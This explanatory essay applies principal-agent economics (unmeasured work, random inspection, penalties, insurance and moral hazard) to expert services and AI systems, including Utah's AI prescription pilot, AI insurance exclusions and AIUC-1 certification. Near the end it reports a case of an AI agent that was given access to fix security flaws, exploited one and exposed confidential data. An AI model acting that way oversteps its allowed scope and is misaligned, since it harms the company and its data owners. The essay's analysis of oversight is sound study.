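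### Work that nobody measures

A review can include only what somebody has measured. A surgeon who removes healthy appendixes without complications will have an excellent record if reviewers count only complications. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when a job has several parts, paying for the measured part can be worse than paying a fixed wage.

Their example was teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to teach the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Both may be right, because a bonus affects how teachers divide their time as well as how hard they work.

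Suppose a surgeon is content to work eight hours a day for a salary, and the value of his day's work is the hours he spends on diagnosis multiplied by the hours he spends operating. If the hospital asks him to divide the day equally, the value is 4 × 4 = 16. Now suppose the hospital pays a bonus for operating, which it can measure, but not for diagnosis, which it can't. Every hour he moves from diagnosis to operating earns him more money. He might now work ten hours and spend them all operating, which would make the value 10 × 0 = 0. Even a small bonus would have this effect if he found the two kinds of work equally tiring.

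In Holmstrom and Milgrom's version, a builder can finish a job on time, which the homeowner can measure, or pay attention to detail, which she can't. If attention to detail is essential and takes time the builder could spend finishing sooner, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus for punctuality. This is true even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so making him bear all the risk of the measured results would not help.

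They found some support for this in how firms pay people. Electronics companies tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where each salesperson's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, a franchisee keeps at least 90% of extra sales, while the manager of an identical company-owned restaurant typically gets no explicit bonus. They suggest that the franchisee has a reason to protect the long-term value of the business because he also owns it, while a manager given a sales bonus might sacrifice that value for this year's sales.

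This problem is likely to be worst in expert work, because the judgement the principal hired the expert for is often the hardest part to measure. A hospital can count operations and complications much more easily than operations that should not have happened. But the damage depends on the parts of the job competing for the expert's effort. If studying the scan closely also makes the operation easier, a bonus for avoiding complications will encourage better diagnosis too. The hospital can sometimes separate the tasks, for example by having one doctor decide who needs surgery and another perform it.

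The fixed salary works in this model only because the agent is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. Within that amount he does not care how he divides his time, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that he will divide it as the principal prefers. This assumes some goodwill, though much less than the loyalty that Arrow thought an economy needs.

### Arrow's doubts and the theorists' reply

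Arrow thought that the theory explained many contracts that had puzzled economists, but he doubted that it described their terms, which are generally far simpler than those in the models. Doctor and patient fit the model almost perfectly, he wrote, yet doctors' fees do not depend on the outcome. Malpractice liability links the two slightly, but it requires special kinds of evidence and does not cover ordinary shirking. The theory also explains why sharecropping exists, but it implies that the tenant's share should vary with the weather and the soil. In practice, custom sets the share, which is remarkably uniform from farm to farm.

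Arrow thought the models left out three things. One was the cost of complexity. Somebody has to write a detailed contract, both sides have to understand it, and somebody has to verify which terms apply. MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) made the related point that a court can enforce an employee's performance pay only if it can verify the performance, and that verifiable measures are hard to find. Hart and Holmstrom conceded that the theory's "extreme sensitivity to informational variables" was at odds with reality, but they thought the cost of writing contracts only partly explained the mismatch. A simple contract may also be more robust, because it still works reasonably well when the principal has misjudged the odds or the agent has more ways of responding than she expected.

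Arrow's second omission was the vagueness of real monitoring. Professors judge students, and superiors judge executives, by criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Bhaskar, Olszewski and Wiseman (2024) have since modelled a principal who evaluates the agent subjectively. They found that the two can come close to full efficiency if they deal with each other repeatedly, are patient enough, and announce their views of the performance at the same time. So a fee can rest on an opinion, but the opinion must have some connection with the quality of the work, which is doubtful when a patient is judging a surgeon.

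The third omission was that many rewards and penalties are social rather than monetary. Arrow meant professional ethics, which people absorb during their training and which formal punishments and reputation help to enforce. The theorists can account for reputation fairly well. Hart and Holmstrom describe a manager who receives no bonus but whose future pay depends on how able employers think he is. If employers give equal weight to his latest results and their previous opinion, and he values next year's income at 90% of this year's, the prospect of better pay motivates him as much as an 82% share of output would. They also cite Mark Wolfson's study of oil-drilling partnerships, whose managers had a tax reason to complete fewer wells than their investors wanted. Concern for reputation reduced the problem but did not remove it.

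Conscience is harder to fit into the theory, and the theorists' best answer about doctors' fees seems to depend on it. If the most valuable part of a doctor's work is judgement that nobody can measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument favours a fixed salary over pay by results. But a salary gives the doctor no financial reason to exercise that judgement well. The argument also does little to explain doctors who charge for each operation, since their income rises with the number they perform, whether or not the operations are needed.

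## The inspection view: check a share of decisions and penalise failures

If neither a salary nor a fee per operation gives a surgeon a reason to decide well, a hospital can inspect his decisions. It might ask a second surgeon to re-read the scans from one appendectomy in ten, and fine the first surgeon whenever the operation was clearly unnecessary. Because the surgeon would not know in advance which operations would be reviewed, he would have a reason to take care over all of them. On this view, Arrow was right that principals cannot completely check a specialist's work, but they can rely on partial checks backed by penalties.

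### Rare checks and heavy penalties

The idea owes much to the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that criminals weigh gains against losses like anyone else, and commit an offence if they expect to do better from it than from spending their time on something else. Society can make offending less attractive by convicting more offenders or punishing them more severely.

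Police and courts cost money, so Becker did not try to eliminate crime. He asked how many offences a society should permit. In slightly altered notation, his answer was the number that minimises the total loss

*L* = *D* + *C* + *bkFN*,

where *D* is the net harm from offences, *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, *k* is the chance of conviction, *F* is the punishment and *N* is the number of offences. The factor *b* converts the offender's suffering into a cost to society as a whole. It is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money. It is more than one for prison, because the prisoner loses his freedom and other people have to pay for the guards.

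Raising *k* takes more police, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. A 10% chance of a $1,000 fine and a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine both cost an offender $100 on average, but the second needs far fewer convictions. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about this average, society should make the chance of conviction tiny and the punishment enormous. The case is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare heavy fine then deters them more than a frequent light one. He thought this might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few criminals but punished them harshly.

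Experienced judges thought that the certainty of punishment deterred people more than its severity, and studies of seven serious crimes in the United States usually found the same. Becker inferred that criminals tend to like risk, in which case it is better to convict more of them and punish them less. This inference holds only if criminals calculate as he assumed, and it may not apply to surgeons, who are probably more cautious than criminals.

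### Checking only some reports

A hospital has an advantage over the police because its surgeons report what they decided and why, which can help it choose which decisions to check. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out which reports a principal should check when each check costs money.

In Townsend's model, a borrower's income depends on luck. The borrower knows the income, but the lender can learn it only through a costly audit, which always reveals the truth. The two agree in advance when an audit will take place and how much the borrower will pay. The borrower will stick to the agreement only if it meets two conditions:

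1. Without an audit, the payment is always the same amount. If it could vary, the borrower would always claim to owe the smallest amount.
2. With an audit, the payment plus the cost of the audit is less than that fixed amount. Otherwise the borrower would not admit to a bad year.

Townsend proved that, under certain assumptions, the best contract of this kind requires audits only when income is low. Such a contract resembles an ordinary bond, in which a company pays its lenders a fixed sum and nobody examines its books unless it fails to pay. An insurance policy that leaves small losses uncovered is similar, since the insurer investigates only when the customer makes a claim.

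The lender does not need to check reports of high income because nobody gains by falsely claiming one. The same reasoning applies to a hospital. If it worries that a surgeon recommends operations to earn fees, it should check his recommendations to operate, not his advice to rest. If it worries that he is lazy, it should check only his advice to rest.

Townsend also found that the lender need not audit every low report. In an invented example, a clinic earns $100,000 in a good year and $30,000 in a bad one, and owes its lender $60,000 after a good year and $20,000 after a bad one. After a good year, an honest owner keeps $40,000. An owner who falsely reports a bad year keeps $80,000 if he is not audited, but the contract can leave him with nothing if he is. If the lender audits half of all reports of a bad year, lying brings the owner $40,000 on average, no more than honesty does.

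The more a liar can lose, the fewer audits the lender needs. If the law allowed the owner to keep $20,000 whatever he had done, the lender would have to audit two-thirds of the bad reports. If the owner could lose something that no gain would compensate for, the lender could make audits as rare as it liked. Townsend mentioned bank inspections, tax audits and corporations' checks on their own divisions as real examples of random checking.

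An accountant can usually establish what a clinic earned, but it is much harder to establish whether a patient needed an operation. Townsend's model leaves out this difficulty because its audits never make mistakes.

### How much inspection is enough

A simple condition shows how much the inspector's skill matters. Suppose that an agent gains *g* from a bad decision, such as an unnecessary operation. The principal inspects each decision with probability *p*. If the decision is bad, the inspector recognises this with probability *q*, the detection rate, and the agent then pays a penalty *F*. A bad decision therefore costs the agent *pqF* on average. If he is indifferent to risk and has no scruples, he will behave well when

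*pqF* ≥ *g*.

The lowest inspection rate that achieves this is *p* = *g*/(*qF*). If each inspection costs *c*, the cheapest deterrent costs *cg*/(*qF*) per decision.

James's model of monitoring combines *p* and *q* into a single chance of catching the agent, as Becker's *k* does. Separating them is useful because a principal can raise *p* by spending more on inspections, but *q* depends on what the inspector knows. In the illustration below, a bad decision earns the agent $100 and the penalty is $1,000.

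| Detection rate *q* | Cost of one inspection | Share of decisions to inspect | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 10% | $5 |
| 0.5 | $100 | 20% | $20 |
| 0.2 | $200 | 50% | $100 |
| 0.08 | $200 | no share is enough | – |

The first row might describe a bookkeeper, whose errors any other bookkeeper can find. Checking one decision in ten is enough, and it costs a twentieth of what the bookkeeper could gain by cheating. The third row describes a specialist whose inspector is less skilled and more expensive. The principal has to inspect half of all decisions and spend an average of $100 per decision, which is as much as the specialist could gain by cheating.

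Whether $100 is too much depends on the harm it prevents. If the specialist is overcharging, the client loses only what the specialist gains, so inspection costs at least as much as the fraud. An unnecessary operation may harm the patient far more than it benefits the surgeon. If each unnecessary operation does $2,000 of harm and an unwatched surgeon would perform one on one patient in ten, inspection would prevent $200 of harm per patient for $100.

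In the last row, even inspecting every decision would cost a dishonest agent only $80 on average, so cheating would still pay. Inspection can deter this agent only if *q* is at least *g*/*F*, which is 10% here.

Arrow's conclusion therefore holds in some cases and fails in others. An inspector who misses four bad decisions out of five can still keep the agent honest. Principals have to rely on trust when the detection rate is below *g*/*F*, or when inspection would cost more than the harm it prevents. A patient who inspected her own surgeon would have a detection rate close to zero, but a hospital that can call on other surgeons may have a much higher one.

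As in James's model, inspection that can't deter an agent by itself still reduces how much good faith the principal needs from him. In the last row, inspecting everything cuts the agent's average gain from cheating from $100 to $20, so a weaker conscience is enough to keep him honest. This assumes that inspection doesn't change his conscience. Huang's model gives some reason to doubt that assumption, and only evidence from real workplaces can settle the question.

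### Why not just raise the penalty?

Becker's argument suggests that a principal can cheaply make up for poor inspectors by raising the penalty. If the penalty in the last row were $10,000 instead of $1,000, the principal would need to inspect only one decision in eight, at a cost of $25 per decision. But agents cannot pay more than they have. If a specialist could lose at most $400, even the inspector who recognises one bad decision in five could not deter him, because the average penalty for a bad decision would be at most $80. An employer can also threaten dismissal, but this threat is weak if the specialist could easily find an equally good job.

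Severe penalties can also make inspectors reluctant to find fault. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. A surgeon who reviews a colleague's work may hesitate to call an operation unnecessary if that finding would end the colleague's career. If doubling the penalty halves the detection rate, the expected penalty stays the same.

Inspectors also condemn good decisions by mistake. Let *e* be the probability that an inspector finds fault with a decision that was right. An honest agent then pays *peF* on average, so honesty saves him only the difference between the two average penalties, and the condition becomes

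*p*(*q* − *e*)*F* ≥ *g*.

Suppose the inspector recognises 20% of bad decisions and wrongly condemns 5% of good ones. With a $1,000 penalty, the principal now has to inspect 67% of decisions instead of 50%, and an honest specialist pays an average of about $33 per decision in undeserved fines. Raising the penalty to $10,000 cuts the inspection rate to 6.7%, but the average stays at $33 because the fines are ten times larger but ten times rarer. In general, the lowest inspection rate that deters bad decisions costs an honest specialist *eg*/(*q* − *e*) per decision, whatever the penalty.

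So a heavier penalty saves money on inspectors, but it concentrates the burden on an unlucky few honest specialists without reducing the average. As with pay by results, specialists might demand higher pay for bearing this risk, or avoid awkward cases. Becker allowed that society might object to punishing a few offenders heavily while the rest go free, which would favour more convictions and milder punishments. In a later lecture, he added that the state should consider how likely it is to punish innocent people. Such mistakes are probably more likely in specialised work, because an inspector who knows less than the specialist may take an unusual but correct decision for a bad one.

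### The temptation to stop looking

When inspection works, the principal has a reason to stop doing it. If every surgeon behaves well, the hospital pays for inspections that find nothing. It could save the money by quietly stopping, but surgeons would eventually notice and would no longer be deterred.

Suppose the hospital decides each day whether to inspect. An inspection costs $50 and always reveals a bad decision, and catching one is worth $500 to the hospital, so inspecting is worthwhile only if at least one decision in ten is bad. If surgeons never made bad decisions, the hospital would stop inspecting, and if they often did, it would inspect every decision and they would stop. With the earlier gain of $100 and penalty of $1,000, the only stable outcome is for surgeons to make bad decisions 10% of the time and for the hospital to inspect 10% of decisions. A heavier penalty would let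 the hospital inspect less, but it would not reduce the share of bad decisions unless it also made catching them more valuable to the hospital.

The hospital does better if it can commit to inspecting even when it expects to find nothing. Townsend assumed that borrower and lender both know of a machine or urn that selects reports for audit at the agreed odds. In practice, a hospital might give an independent inspector a separate budget and a fixed quota of cases, and publish the number of inspections so surgeons can see that inspections continue.

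If an inspector never finds an error, the inspections may be deterring errors or the inspector may be missing them. The hospital can test this by slipping old cases with known errors into the inspector's pile. The share of these errors that the inspector catches is an estimate of *q*, which the hospital needs anyway to set the inspection rate.

### Inspecting a proposal before accepting it

A principal who can inspect a recommendation before acting on it may not need penalties. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must choose one of *n* options. Option *i* is worth *X*ᵢ to her and *Y*ᵢ to her agent. The agent knows all these values but may lie about them. The principal knows only the probability distribution of each *X*ᵢ, but can learn *X*ᵢ itself by paying an inspection cost *c*ᵢ.

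One way for her to use the agent works as follows:

1. The principal announces an eligible set, such as all options worth at least $8,000 to her.
2. The agent proposes one option.
3. The principal inspects that option. She accepts it if it is eligible, and otherwise takes nothing.

The agent gains nothing by exaggerating, because the principal will find out the true value before she accepts. He does best to propose the eligible option he likes most. That may not be the best option for her, so she has to set the threshold high enough to rule out mediocre proposals but low enough that he is likely to have something to propose.

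Suppose a clinic is choosing among 50 software packages. One is worth $10,000 to it and the others are worthless. Each inspection costs $200. If the clinic searches alone, it will inspect about 25 packages on average, at a cost of about $5,000. If it announces that it will accept only a package worth $10,000, a consultant who wants a sale has to name the right one, and the clinic spends $200 to check it. But if an inspection cost more than any package was worth, the clinic would do better to pick one without inspecting any.

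Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if consulting the agent is free, a principal who uses the better of these two methods, inspecting a single proposal or choosing blindly, gets at least a third of what the best possible procedure would give her. Let *A* be the average value of the option that looks best in advance, and let *B* be the average of the highest *X*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ, counted as zero if every option costs more to inspect than it is worth. They prove that no procedure can guarantee more than *A* + *B* on average without knowing the agent's preferences. Choosing blindly gives *A*, and inspecting a single proposal gives at least *B*/2 if she sets the threshold well. If the better method gives *M*, then *A* is at most *M* and *B* is at most 2*M*, so the best procedure can give at most 3*M*.

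A third is a better guarantee than it may sound, because it covers the worst case and because computing the best procedure exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly for every large problem. The guarantee rises to a half if all options cost the same to inspect, and falls if consulting the agent is expensive. If the consultation costs a quarter of *B*, for example, the guarantee is only a quarter of the best result.

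The model lets the principal use an expert who has no loyalty to her and faces no fine. But an inspection has to reveal what an option is worth to her, so the method is better suited to a clinic that can try out software than to a patient who cannot judge an operation. The principal also inspects every proposal she considers, instead of a sample. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave random inspection as an open problem, though they note that it could help by changing what the expert proposes.

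### Utah's AI prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that allows an AI system to prescribe acne treatments. Nolla Health, the company that runs it, examines patients through an app that asks about their medical history and scans their faces. The pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor. *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the amount of inspection will fall in three stages.

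| Stage | Patients | Inspection by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case involving a side effect or an escalation |

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

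The last stage combines targeted checks, like those in Townsend's bond, with random ones. Checking every side effect focuses on the cases most likely to involve a mistake. The random sample can catch errors that patients don't notice, such as a prescription for someone who would have recovered without it. In the first stage, the physicians can also correct errors before they reach patients, whether or not the inspections make the company more careful.

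The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla Health to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. Any change needs the written consent of all parties, so the company cannot decide alone to stop inspecting when the results look good. The agreement runs for twelve months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. Unlike an AI system, the company can pay damages, so it has a financial reason to prevent errors that patients or inspectors are likely to discover.

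Who does the inspecting matters too. Utah had already allowed another company, Doctronic, to test an AI system that renews existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system generally agreed with physicians in its first five months. But the sample was small, and the physicians who reviewed the cases worked with Doctronic. The state has since started an independent review.

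### What a clean record can reveal

Inspection can deter an agent from going wrong and measure how often it does. Deterrence depends on the share of decisions that the principal inspects, so a 10% sample can work as well in a small clinic as in a large one. Measurement depends mainly on the number of decisions inspected, which must be large when errors are rare.

Suppose that an error occurs in a fraction *r* of cases, independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5%:

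(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. When *r* is small, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 100 patients suffer no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could easily be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without serious harm, the limit is 0.6%, which would still mean 600 serious injuries among 100,000 users of the app. The first 100 cases also give little evidence of how safe the AI would be alone, because two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it.

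These numbers may be adequate for acne creams, which doctors already know to be fairly safe, but they would be far too small for a treatment in which a rare mistake could kill. To show that the rate of fatal errors was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 cases without a death. If the app issued 10,000 prescriptions a month and physicians reviewed a tenth of them, reviewing that many would take 30 months, and the pilot lasts only twelve. Reviewing every reported side effect helps only with harms that patients notice.

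The 95% target has a similar weakness. If physicians would disagree with 8% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on its first 100 patients by luck. The target also treats all disagreements alike, although choosing a slightly stronger cream matters much less than mistaking another disease for acne.

These calculations assume that the physicians recognise every error they review. If they recognise only a fraction *q*, a clean record is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3/(*qn*). For example, if they recognise one error in five, 500 clean reviews are compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, five times the limit given by the simple rule.

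## The insurance view: let someone else carry the risk that the agent fails

Inspectors miss some of a surgeon's mistakes, and some operations fail however careful the surgeon is. Insurance can pay for the damage in both cases. Under what Arrow called ideal insurance, an insurer would cover the patient's whole loss, so she would not need to judge her surgeon.

Insurers can make such promises because they pool many risks. Suppose each of 10,000 patients has a 5% chance of losing $100,000 through a failed operation. The insurer can expect to pay about $5,000 per patient, and if the failures are independent, the actual average will rarely differ from this by more than about $440. Arrow pointed out that a cautious patient would rather pay a premium of $5,000, plus somewhat more to cover the insurer's own costs, than face the risk. For simplicity, he treated failure to recover as a loss that money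 could measure, which is more realistic for lost wages than for death.

### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Spence and Zeckhauser, in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, describe the purpose of insurance as protecting cautious people from the full consequences of bad luck. But few losses are purely bad luck. Arrow gave the example of a fire, which may be largely outside the owner's control but is more likely if the owner is careless. An insurer that cannot tell careful owners from careless ones has to pay both, which gives owners less reason to prevent fires.

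According to Arnott and Stiglitz, this moral hazard arises whenever risk-averse people buy insurance and nobody can perfectly monitor how carefully they avoid accidents. They also show that, except in a few limiting cases, a competitive insurance market does worse than it could, even given that insurers cannot observe care.

Insuring a specialist's work is even harder, because the person who buys the policy may not be the one whose care affects the risk. People often confuse three contracts that affect behaviour differently.

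| Contract | What the insurer pays for | Behaviour it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Cost cover, such as health insurance | The client's bills | The client accepts more services, and the agent has less reason to keep the bill down |
| Failure cover | The client's loss when the work fails, whoever is at fault | The client chooses agents less carefully, and the agent takes less care if failure costs him nothing |
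| Liability cover, such as malpractice insurance | Damages that the agent owes a client | The agent takes less care |

Only failure cover frees the principal from having to judge the agent. A patient with cost cover can still have a useless operation, and a patient whose surgeon has liability cover must usually show that the surgeon was at fault to be compensated. Arrow thought trust was necessary because failure cover did not exist.

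### Arrow and Pauly on covering costs

In 1963, insurance paid for only a fifth to a quarter of American medical spending. Arrow called the case for insurance of all sorts "overwhelming" and concluded that the government should provide it where the market did not. He knew that insured patients used more care, but did not think this weakened the case.

Pauly (1968) replied in *The Economics of Moral Hazard: Comment* that a patient with full cover demands care as though it were free, although the premium has to pay for it. Suppose 1,000 people share a policy that pays all their medical bills. A visit to the doctor costs $100, and each member would value an extra visit at $40. None of them would make the visit without insurance, but with it the visit adds only 10 cents to a member's own premium, so they all go. Everyone's premium then rises by $100 to pay for a visit they value at $40.

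Pauly compared this to a prisoners' dilemma. The members would all be better off if they all used less medical care, but none gains by doing so alone. If each member values the protection against large bills at less than $60, they would be better off without the policy. Pauly concluded that some medical expenses should remain uninsured even if everybody dislikes risk.

Arrow conceded that complete insurance is no longer ideal when insurance affects how much care people demand, and thought the point "worth making strongly". But Pauly's argument doesn't weaken Arrow's case for complete insurance where patients would have the same amount of treatment at any price, as is roughly true of appendectomies.

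Some of the extra care that insured people use is valuable treatment they could not otherwise afford, rather than waste. *Distinguishing moral hazard from access for high-cost healthcare under insurance* describes an experiment that tried to separate the two by asking people whether they would have an expensive treatment if they had no insurance, ordinary insurance or an indemnity policy, which pays cash they can keep if they decline treatment. Insured people were about five times as likely as uninsured people to accept. If a low price were the main reason, people with ordinary insurance should have accepted much more often than people with the indemnity policy. In one sample the difference was only about 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, though the true difference could have been as large as 17 points. The choices were also hypothetical.

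An experiment in Oregon found signs of both effects. In 2008, the state used a lottery to offer some uninsured people Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. According to the summary in *The Impact of Moral Hazard on Healthcare Utilization in Public Hospitals*, emergency visits rose by 40%, including visits for problems that did not need emergency care. Medicaid also reduced depression and financial strain, but did not significantly improve blood pressure or cholesterol.

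### Deductibles and coinsurance

Insurers commonly leave part of a loss with the customer. Under a deductible, the customer pays everything up to a fixed amount and the insurer pays the rest. Under coinsurance, the insurer pays only a percentage of the loss. Both arrangements can discourage unnecessary claims, but Arrow proved that they would make sense even if insurance did not affect behaviour.

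His first proposition concerns an insurer that charges more than its average payout, and charges the same premium for any two policies with the same average payout. A cautious customer will then prefer a policy with a deductible and full cover above it. Suppose that a patient has a 10% chance of a $2,000 bill and a 10% chance of a $10,000 bill. She can choose between two policies:

| Bill | She pays with 50% coinsurance | She pays with a $4,000 deductible |
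|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $10,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

Either policy pays out $600 on average, so the premium is the same. The deductible leaves her with more of the small bill and less of the large one, which is better for someone who dislikes risk. She keeps some of the risk because the insurer's markup makes full coverage too expensive.

Arrow's second proposition, which he credited to Karl Borch, assumes that the insurer dislikes risk too and has no costs besides claims. The best policy then involves coinsurance, with the insurer and the buyer sharing every additional dollar of loss.

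Pauly's argument adds another reason for coinsurance. A patient who valued a $100 visit at $40 would go if she had to pay 20% of the price, but not if she had to pay 50%. But this works only if she knows what the visit is worth, which is doubtful when she is buying a credence good and has to guess which tests she needs. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, a review of the evidence, reports that deductibles consistently reduce spending but cut needed and unneeded care alike.

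### What insured customers pay for computer repairs

Insurance can affect the specialist's honesty as well as the client's demand. The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* describes an experiment on computer repair shops that Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter published in 2016. The shops did not know they were taking part. The average repair cost about €70 in the control group. When the customer mentioned that an insurer would reimburse the bill, the average rose by more than 80%, to over €125.

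The researchers traced most of the increase to unnecessary parts and inflated working time, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer call overtreatment and overcharging. When the researchers surveyed repair shops, the main explanation was that insured customers were less likely to worry about the cost. The shops were therefore responding to customers having less reason to object, which economists call second-degree moral hazard.

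The experiment measures how much insurance adds to the bill, not the total amount of cheating, since some of the €70 bills may also have been inflated. Surgeons may behave differently from repair shops, but the result shows that insuring the client's costs can make a credence problem worse.

An insurer can try to prevent this by checking the bills. *The effect of insurance on pricing strategies and fraud* (Richter, Schiller and Stöckl, 2022) models insurers that audit repair claims and fine shops for overcharging.

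### Malpractice liability

Liability cover solves one problem with penalties, that a surgeon may not have enough money to pay the damages, but it also moves the penalty from him to his insurer. Suppose a surgeon must pay $100,000 whenever an operation fails. As before, careful operations fail 5% of the time and careless ones 15%, and being careful takes effort he values at $4,000. Without insurance he will be careful, because care saves him an average of $10,000 in damages per operation.

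If the surgeon buys full cover for a fixed premium, being careful saves him no money. The insurer will expect him to be careless and charge at least $15,000 per operation, instead of the $5,000 it could charge if he were careful. It could keep him careful by making him pay $40,000 of each claim, since reducing the risk of failure by ten percentage points would then save him $4,000 on average. The premium could fall to about $3,000, but he would have to pay the $40,000 even when an operation failed despite his care.

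Experience rating, which bases the premium on the customer's own claims record, can have a similar effect. If each claim raised the surgeon's future premiums by more than $40,000 in total, he would have a reason to be careful. A premium based only on his specialty and location would give him no such reason, though he might still fear the stress and bad publicity of a lawsuit.

Liability can also make doctors too cautious. A doctor may order a useless scan because it would help in court, particularly if the patient's insurer is paying. This is called defensive medicine. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with serious heart disease and found in 1996 that legal reforms directly limiting doctors' liability reduced hospital spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications. In 2019, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared American service members,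 who could not sue over treatment in military hospitals, with their families, who could. Doctors' immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

These studies suggest that some of the care liability produces does patients little good, but they do not rule out that liability also deters carelessness. In the military hospitals, for example, doctors who were immune when treating a soldier could still face a claim over the soldier's spouse, and probably kept many of the same habits for both.

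### Insurers as inspectors

An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to prevent them. It can refuse to cover careless agents, require safety measures, audit the work or charge more after a claim. It may also employ experts whom no single client could afford. Fortune (2025) reports historical examples from Rune Kvist, a founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents. These include UL Labs, which emerged from the insurance industry to test electrical appliances, and the crash-test standards that car insurers developed.

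Insurers sometimes have to rely on the people they want to check. Arrow noted that a doctor who certifies that a treatment is necessary acts as a "controlling agent" for the health insurer, although nobody controls the doctor. He thought this might partly explain why insurance for surgery and hospital care was more common than insurance for general practice, since other people in a hospital can casually see what a doctor is doing. He also thought the incentive to keep costs down was strongest in prepaid plans, where the same group provides both the insurance and the care.

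The insurer's checks can replace the principal's only for harms that cost the insurer money. A malpractice insurer has little reason to look for healthy appendixes that a surgeon removed without complications, because those patients rarely claim. A health insurer does have a reason, because it paid for the operations. But it could also save money by refusing operations that patients need. A patient can rely on an insurer's inspection only to the extent that the insurer's losses match hers and its inspectors can recognise bad work.

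### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI-related losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it to the period before insurers began to write special terms for hacking. In January 2026, Verisk, whose ISO unit drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI:

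- CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a general liability policy;
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury;
- CG 35 08 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage from a policy on products and completed work.

The definition is broad, covering any machine-based learning system trained on data that can "create content or responses", as quoted in Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Jergler (2026) cites a lawyer in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* who observed that more insurers were asking state regulators to let them use the exclusions.

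Some insurers go further with an "absolute" exclusion, the text of which appears in *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to a forum of the Lloyd's insurance market. It removes cover for claims arising from any use of AI by anyone, including claims over promises made by a chatbot or over the policyholder's failure to notice that somebody else's material came from an AI system.

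Insurers have not settled on one approach to AI. In September, Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not address AI and that no clear standard existed. By November, exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, says it will still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

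Agents that use access they were deliberately given are a harder case. Claims Journal describes a company that lets an AI agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one and exposes confidential data. The company suffers a loss, but there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the outset. Some insurers might also decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event.

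### Cover for AI agents and the tests behind it

Other insurers sell the cover that these exclusions remove. Armilla AI, AXA XL and Munich Re's AiSure offer policies against risks such as false output and models that perform worse than expected. Cover for poor performance is close to Arrow's failure cover, though both sides must be able to measure the performance target.

Insurers differ in how much they inspect. Testudo, which covers businesses that use other companies' generative AI, promised not to require invasive audits. Its co-founder told S&P Global that it could quote a price within an hour, based on broad facts about the customer's business, the AI application and the company that supplies the underlying model. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that a start-up called Harbor instead wants to monitor every AI agent a customer runs, block bad decisions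 and insure the remaining risk.

AIUC bases its insurance on a certificate called AIUC-1. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists the requirements, which include an alert system that flags high-risk output for human review and outside tests for harmful output at least every three months. Auditors also review the certified company's policies and controls each year. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain insurance based on the certificate. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* says certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

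Even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three from the discussion of inspection, or 600 failures in a million similar conversations. Real customers may also do things the testers did not think of.

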